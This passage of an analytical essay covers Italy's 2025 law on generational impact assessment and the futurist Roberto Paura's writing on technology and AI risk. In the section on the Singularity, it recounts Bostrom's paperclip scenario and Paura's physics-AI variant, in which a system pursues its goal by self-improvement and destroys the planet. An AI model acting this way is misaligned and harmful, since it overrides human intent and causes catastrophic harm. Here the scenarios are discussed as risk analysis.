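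The finished report would go to Parliament with the bill. Members could then raise the two years to three by amendment, without a new assessment. If the government disliked the report, it could put the same measure into a decree-law and argue that no assessment was required. A youth association challenging the result in court could not rely on the principle in Law 167 alone, because a later law can depart from an earlier one of the same rank. Article 9 would be of little use in a case about pensions. The constitution's rules on sustainable public debt would give the association a stronger argument.

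### How far has anyone applied it?

Law 167, dated 10 November 2025, gave the government 60 days from its entry into force to organise a national observatory on the generational impact of laws, and 180 days to issue the decree with the criteria. The first deadline fell early in 2026 and the second around May or June. In March 2026 Giovannini and Milano described the law as still in transition from approval to application and asked the government to activate the observatory as soon as possible, so the government had apparently missed the first deadline. They were writing before the second deadline, so their account doesn't show whether the government met it. No national bill is known to have gone through a full assessment under the new rules.

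Towns have more experience. Parma began in 2023 by giving each measure in its three-year plan one of four labels. A grant for start-ups run by people under 35 counts as generational, and a park that the young will probably use most is potentially generational. Measures that treat all ages alike are neutral, and those that damage young people's prospects, such as heavy borrowing to cover current spending, are "anti-generational". Since January 2024 Parma has also had guidelines for labelling new council decisions. Bologna followed with its own in May 2024, and the national association of municipalities has published a common method. The towns that tried it mostly struggled with a shortage of data broken down by age and of staff who could build indicators.

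Parma's labels concern residents aged 15 to 35, and the 2022 national guidelines use a similar range, 14 to 35. Nearly all of these people can vote or soon will be able to. Such an assessment can easily leave out the unborn. For example, a cash bonus for everyone under 35, paid for with a thirty-year loan, would count as generational because young people receive the money, but also as anti-generational because taxpayers would be repaying it for the next thirty years. If ministries copy the local practice, the law could become a useful check on youth policy but do rather little for future generations.

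The civil service is at a similarly early stage with foresight. The National School of Administration teaches it, and its 2025 study involved four ministries and the civil protection department. Di Donato and Miggiano concluded from that study that foresight is neither central to Italian administration nor politically relevant. With the environment ministry, the school also produced *Strategic foresight e sviluppo sostenibile* (2025), a survey of methods officials could use when they revise the national sustainable development strategy. On foreign policy, the Agency for Peacebuilding's *Strategic Foresight e Prevenzione dei Conflitti in Politica Estera* (2025) called for a permanent system in place of occasional exercises. According to the report, success depends partly on whether anyone inside the foreign ministry asks for a long-term view.

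### Do such bodies work without authority, staff or money?

Institutions for the future are often weak because they lack a firm legal basis, a secretariat and a budget. The Italian observatory seems to be a clear example. It can monitor, study and make proposals, but the law provides no new money for it, and its members receive neither pay nor travel expenses.

Germany has tested a similar check for longer. Since 2017 an independent centre there has examined federal bills for their effects on people aged 12 to 27. No law requires its checks, the government may disregard them, and the centre has limited resources. Even so, by 2024 it had screened more than 500 proposals, over 60 a year, and published hundreds of reports. France has had a youth clause since 2016 that leaves assessments to each ministry. The prime minister's office can send the work back if an assessment is missing or too thin,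 but ministries have carried out few assessments. Giovannini and Milano attribute this to the clause not being legally binding, but the German check isn't binding either. The difference is more likely due to Germany having people whose whole job is to do the checks.

This supports the objection on staff more than on legal authority, but only in terms of output. Hundreds of reports do not prove that they changed any German law. The United Nations University's *Parliamentary Committees for the Future* has a table showing which such bodies around the world have survived, though survival does not prove influence either. Finland's committee, which dates from 1993, is still active, whereas Israel's commission for future generations lasted only from 2001 to 2006. Of the first eleven bodies in the table, seven were active, two had been disbanded and two had failed.

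Italy's arrangement is the opposite of Germany's. The law requires assessments, but nobody has been hired to do them. Ministries that are short of time and data can comply by adding a paragraph to a form. Giovannini and Milano recognise this danger and ask for technically independent assessors with qualified staff, which would mean changing the clause that rules out new spending. Hiring a few dozen people would probably make the law more effective than a stronger statement of principle would, and would cost very little compared with the €280 million a year in interest on one hypothetical pension bill.

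## How does he judge the risks of technology and AI?

Anyone hired to assess how laws affect future generations would soon have to deal with artificial intelligence. Paura has written about it for a decade, mostly in book reviews and essays for the online magazine *Quaderni d'Altri Tempi*. His main worry has shifted from what machines might do by themselves to what their owners do with them, though he has never entirely stopped worrying about the first.

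### The Singularity, paperclips and horses

Paura (2016), in *Singularity believers and the new utopia of transhumanism*, studied people who hope that technology will abolish ageing and death. Many of them await the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to describe. He compares this belief, which includes a predicted date (around 2040, according to the inventor Ray Kurzweil), to the Christian expectation of the end times. In Paura's survey of three Italian transhumanist groups, 68% expected someone to find a way to prevent biological death within their lifetimes.

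The philosopher Luciano Floridi had grouped people who fear superintelligence with Kurzweil's followers. Paura objected that Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were afraid of what those followers wanted. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit Nick Bostrom, whom Paura counts among the transhumanists and who also wrote the best-known warning about superintelligence.

In *In cerca del fantasma dentro la macchina* ("In search of the ghost in the machine", October 2017), Paura discusses Bostrom's most famous scenario, in which a factory orders an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. Nothing has priority over that order, so the AI makes itself more intelligent to carry it out better, and eventually turns the whole Earth into paperclips. Paura rejects the objection that a really intelligent machine would notice the harm and stop, because it assumes the machine thinks as people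 do. A different kind of intelligence would probably have different values, he argues, and then noticing the harm would give it no reason to stop. He finds the scenario plausible and adds one of his own, in which an AI built for theoretical physics turns the planet into a particle accelerator to test its theories.

This is the closest he comes to discussing alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. He offers no solution, suggesting only that humans may one day need methods like those of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to find such minds and make contact. He also warns against suspecting machines too early. When two Facebook chatbots began using an English nobody could follow, some people wondered whether they were plotting, and Paura took that suspicion as proof that magical thinking persists.

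In *Ci sarà ancora posto per l'Uomo nella società post-lavoro?* ("Will there still be room for Man in the post-work society?"), Paura (2018) expects machines to finish replacing human labour by the end of this century. He borrows Bostrom's comparison with horses, whose number in the United States fell from 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s because engines had taken over their work. Paura wonders whether falling birth rates in rich countries are the start of a similar decline among humans.

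He only asks the question, and the analogy with horses fails at an important point, because people, unlike horses, can vote for a share of the income that machines produce. His remedy depends on their doing so. He wants governments to redistribute income from capital through a basic income well above subsistence, and society to count study, volunteering and care for relatives as paid work. He admitted that these ideas were premature. He also wanted governments to regulate the big platforms without punishing them, since they had given thousands of workers an income that traditional jobs had not.

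### Who controls the machines?

In his September 2019 review of Martin Rees's *On the Future*, Paura blames the economic system more directly than before. Rees lists dangers including eugenics, bioterrorism, superintelligence and experiments that run out of control. He asks for firm regulation and a revised precautionary principle, the rule that calls for caution when nobody yet knows how harmful something is. Without them, he fears, careless scientists will produce another Manhattan Project. Paura goes further and holds "turbocapitalism" responsible for technology's existential risks, as well as for inequality and the destruction of the environment.

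The Manhattan Project is an awkward example for that argument, because rivalry between states can also produce dangerous technology. A government ran the project in wartime, and the Soviet Union soon built its own bomb with no shareholders involved.

The same review covers *Four Futures* by the American writer Peter Frase, who imagines four futures by combining abundance or scarcity with equality or hierarchy. Automation happens in all four. Everyone benefits from it under abundance and equality, while under scarcity and hierarchy the rich, who no longer need workers, withdraw into fortified cities and leave everyone else to die out. Paura concludes that the future looks dark because people have resigned themselves to living through it passively.

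Speaking to iGuzzini in May 2023, Paura divided his field into techno-optimists, who believe technology will eventually solve all of humanity's problems, and techno-realists, among whom he placed himself. Techno-realists distrust such promises and object to the concentration of power in Big Tech, whose visions of the future have become dominant. He denied that this made him a Luddite. He wants people to choose what technology is for, and he thinks they would choose differently from the companies.

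In that interview, Paura said that technology's typically exponential development "allows us to predict" its enormous impact on society. This fits badly with his position, because Kurzweil reasons in much the same way and *Occupare il futuro* is largely a warning against such confidence.

### Ord's one in ten

A month before the interview, in the essay on Musk, Paura wrote that superintelligence was not imminent and might never exist. But he saw nothing wrong with considering the risks of future AI, as long as this did not lead people to neglect present problems. He recalled that people had also dismissed Bill Gates's warnings about a pandemic and the Club of Rome's warnings about endless growth. Those cases show that a dismissed warning can be right, although many dismissed warnings were wrong.

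The essay also reports Toby Ord's estimate that AI not aligned with human values has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, a hundred times his figure for climate change. Paura uses Ord's other figures to defend longtermists against their critics, but he discusses this one, by far the largest, only briefly.

Doubts about whether superintelligence will arrive reduce the figure less than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 1 in 20 chance of causing catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 in 100, still ten times Ord's figure for climate change. Somebody who accepts the 1 in 20 would have to put the chance of arrival below 1 in 50 for climate change to be the larger danger, and "perhaps never" expresses much less doubt than that.

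### The disappointed essay of June 2025

In *La grande (dis)illusione tra IA e next big thing* ("The great (dis)illusion between AI and the next big thing"), Paura asks why a world with talking computers doesn't feel like *Star Trek*. The essay reviews three books, and several of its sharpest lines come from other people.

| Claim about AI | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Machine learning never invents; it reproduces the statistical frequencies of past data | The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli |
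| It finds patterns that mean nothing, such as a link between eating cheese and credit scores | Pasquinelli |
| It is a "plagiarist technology" | The critic Domenico Quaranta, with Paura's agreement |
| Generative AI is a faster statistical variant of ourselves | Paura |
| It has no real predictive capacity | Paura, building on Pasquinelli |
| Its writing is banal and recognisable within a few lines | Paura |
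| The economy's unconscious aim is to replace human beings | Paura |

Paura uses "statistical variant" to mean that people hoped for machines able to do what humans cannot, but got machines that reason like humans and make the same mistakes faster. He notes that until recently one could persuade them that a kilo of iron weighs more than a kilo of hay. In 2017, however, he expected artificial minds to be alien. He doesn't reconcile the two views, though perhaps he thinks that today's systems resemble their training data and later ones will not. If AI systems are as similar to people as he now suggests, the paperclip scenario becomes less likely.

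He also objects that technology companies train their systems on copyrighted texts and images without crediting or paying the people who made them. As a result, artists who had spent years campaigning to move beyond copyright now defend it as their only protection.

He is no more hopeful about quantum computers. Google announced in 2019 that its quantum chip had done in minutes a calculation that would take an ordinary computer 10,000 years, and he calls the announcement a blunder. The uses he now hears about include better GPS and more efficient delivery routes, which he thinks are too modest for a technology built on the discoveries of Bohr and Einstein. He thinks this is because machines do what people want, and people have lost the ability to want anything more ambitious.

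The claim about replacement appears in the last sentence, with no argument but a promise to return to it. It would be hard to test. Cost-cutting explains the same behaviour, since a firm will replace a worker when a machine is cheaper, whatever anyone unconsciously wants. That explanation is also more useful to a government, which can change costs through taxes and labour law. In 2018, Paura thought the end of wage labour could free people if the proceeds were shared out through politics. He seems to object less to machines taking over work than to who decides on it and who gains.

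### Can machine learning invent anything?

Pasquinelli argues that machine learning only maps the statistical frequencies of past data, but this reason is too weak to support his "never". A system that has learned from old material can still combine it in a way nobody has tried, and human inventors also work from what they have read and seen. A single machine proof with a new central idea would refute the claim. Mathematics is a good place to test it because a computer can check a proof line by line and specialists can judge whether its central idea is new.

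A defender of Pasquinelli could still make the narrower claim that machines don't invent new "worlds" in art or politics. Most AI prose may also be as dull as Paura says, because a system's best work doesn't show how good its average work is.

Nobody can check a scenario for 2051 today the way they can check a proof. An AI system might well suggest a future that no official had considered, but people would still have to judge whether it deserved attention. If every ministry gives an AI system a similar request, they may also all get much the same four scenarios. The institute raised this problem in the call for papers for its 2025 conference, where one suggested topic was how to stop generative AI from flattening people's images of the future. A foresight office could test for this cheaply by asking an AI system and a citizens' workshop for twenty scenarios each, hiding which came from where,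 and having readers count how many were really different.

### Can it predict?

Paura bases his claim about prediction on Pasquinelli's view that algorithms cannot recognise anything new. He infers that they will miss weak signals, the faint early signs of change, at a time when catching them can be a matter of life and death. He could be right even if Pasquinelli is wrong about invention, since producing something new is a different skill from spotting it in the news.

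Taken literally, though, "no real predictive capacity" conflicts with his own account of methods, in which analysts study probable futures by extending past trends. He concedes that even simple algorithms could do this decades ago, so by "real" prediction he must mean foreseeing what those trends don't show.

He cites no scored forecasts, which are the usual way to settle whether AI can predict events. In a fair test, an AI system and human forecasters would answer the same questions on the same day, about events that have not happened yet, so that the system cannot have read the answers. Each would receive a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If 20 out of 100 events occurred, a forecaster who answered "20%" every time would score 0.16. If an AI system scored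 0.12 over many such rounds and a human panel scored 0.10, the system would have some predictive capacity, but the panel would still be better. Testing Paura's narrower claim would require a separate score for the questions on which events broke with the trend.

A good result would justify including an AI system alongside the human experts in a Delphi survey, but not filling the panel with ten copies of it, because the copies would make the same errors and their agreement would mean little. Success with questions about the next few months is also limited evidence that the system can forecast 2051.

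According to the call for papers for the institute's conference, "Closed future/Open futures", fascination with machine learning is helping to bring back the old belief in a single, determined future. This worry seems stronger than Paura's. The danger grows as the forecasts improve. A health ministry whose machine forecasts for the next year are usually right may stop asking for scenarios, and then be unprepared when a forecast is wrong.

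### What could a foresight body do about AI?

Paura does not appear to have published a view of the European Union's AI Act or of technical work on alignment. In the Musk essay, the Act comes up only in a quotation from Fabio Chiusi. When iGuzzini's interviewer mentioned Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT, Paura talked about Big Tech without saying whether he supported the block. He is clearer about his general preferences, which are regulation that doesn't punish, redistribution, and a public say in what technology is for.

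A foresight body could help most with the last of these. Suppose the health ministry wants AI systems to monitor old people in their homes. Before the ministry signs a contract, the foresight body could ask patients and nurses what they would accept, and describe a future in which one foreign company runs the system in every region and raises its prices. The ministry might then insist on a short contract and on records that a competitor's software can read.

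Such a unit could do much less about the concentration of power itself. It could publish evidence of the concentration, but competition authorities are responsible for breaking up or fining companies, and for the biggest firms that largely means the European Commission.

Extreme risks are harder still. An office could agree with ministers in advance on what the government would do if, say, an AI system proved able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The office would need engineers and access to the most advanced systems to know when an AI had reached that point. American and Chinese companies build most of those systems, and an Italian office has no power to stop them.

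### Governing technology above the nation

Paura's *Gli ambigui utopisti dello Stato mondiale* ("The ambiguous utopians of the world state", March 2026) reviews a history of the idea of world government. The essay does not discuss AI, but technology comes up repeatedly. Aurelio Peccei, who founded the Club of Rome, called it an illusion that technical progress brings human progress. He expected a system of nation states to go from crisis to crisis unless it acquired global institutions. The historian Arnold Toynbee observed that nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, before the world had united politically.

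Paura also gives the objections to a world state. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that it would need so much power that it would invite a global civil war. After the Second World War, a committee in Chicago drafted a world constitution with a president, a supreme court and a world army. One member was Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, whose wife, Elisabeth Mann Borgese, Paura later wrote about. The jurist Hans Kelsen asked who would decide to set up this state and in whose name the drafters were speaking.

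Paura concludes that the earlier plans were too Western and ignored the real hierarchies of power, and that wealth is now concentrating in a few hands. Citing a 2019 paper by Bostrom, he notes that longtermists have returned to the idea as a possible cure for global risks. He wants people to rethink it in an "emancipatory" form, preferably before they have to do so in the ruins of a third world war. He doesn't describe the institutions this would require.

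Applied to AI, the idea brings two of his concerns into conflict. A world authority that could halt a dangerous project anywhere would reduce the extreme risks. But whoever controlled it would also decide which AI everyone else could have, which is more power than any technology company has now. A treaty with one limited task, such as letting countries inspect each other's largest data centres, would require far less power. It would also address Kelsen's objection, because each government would sign for its own citizens.
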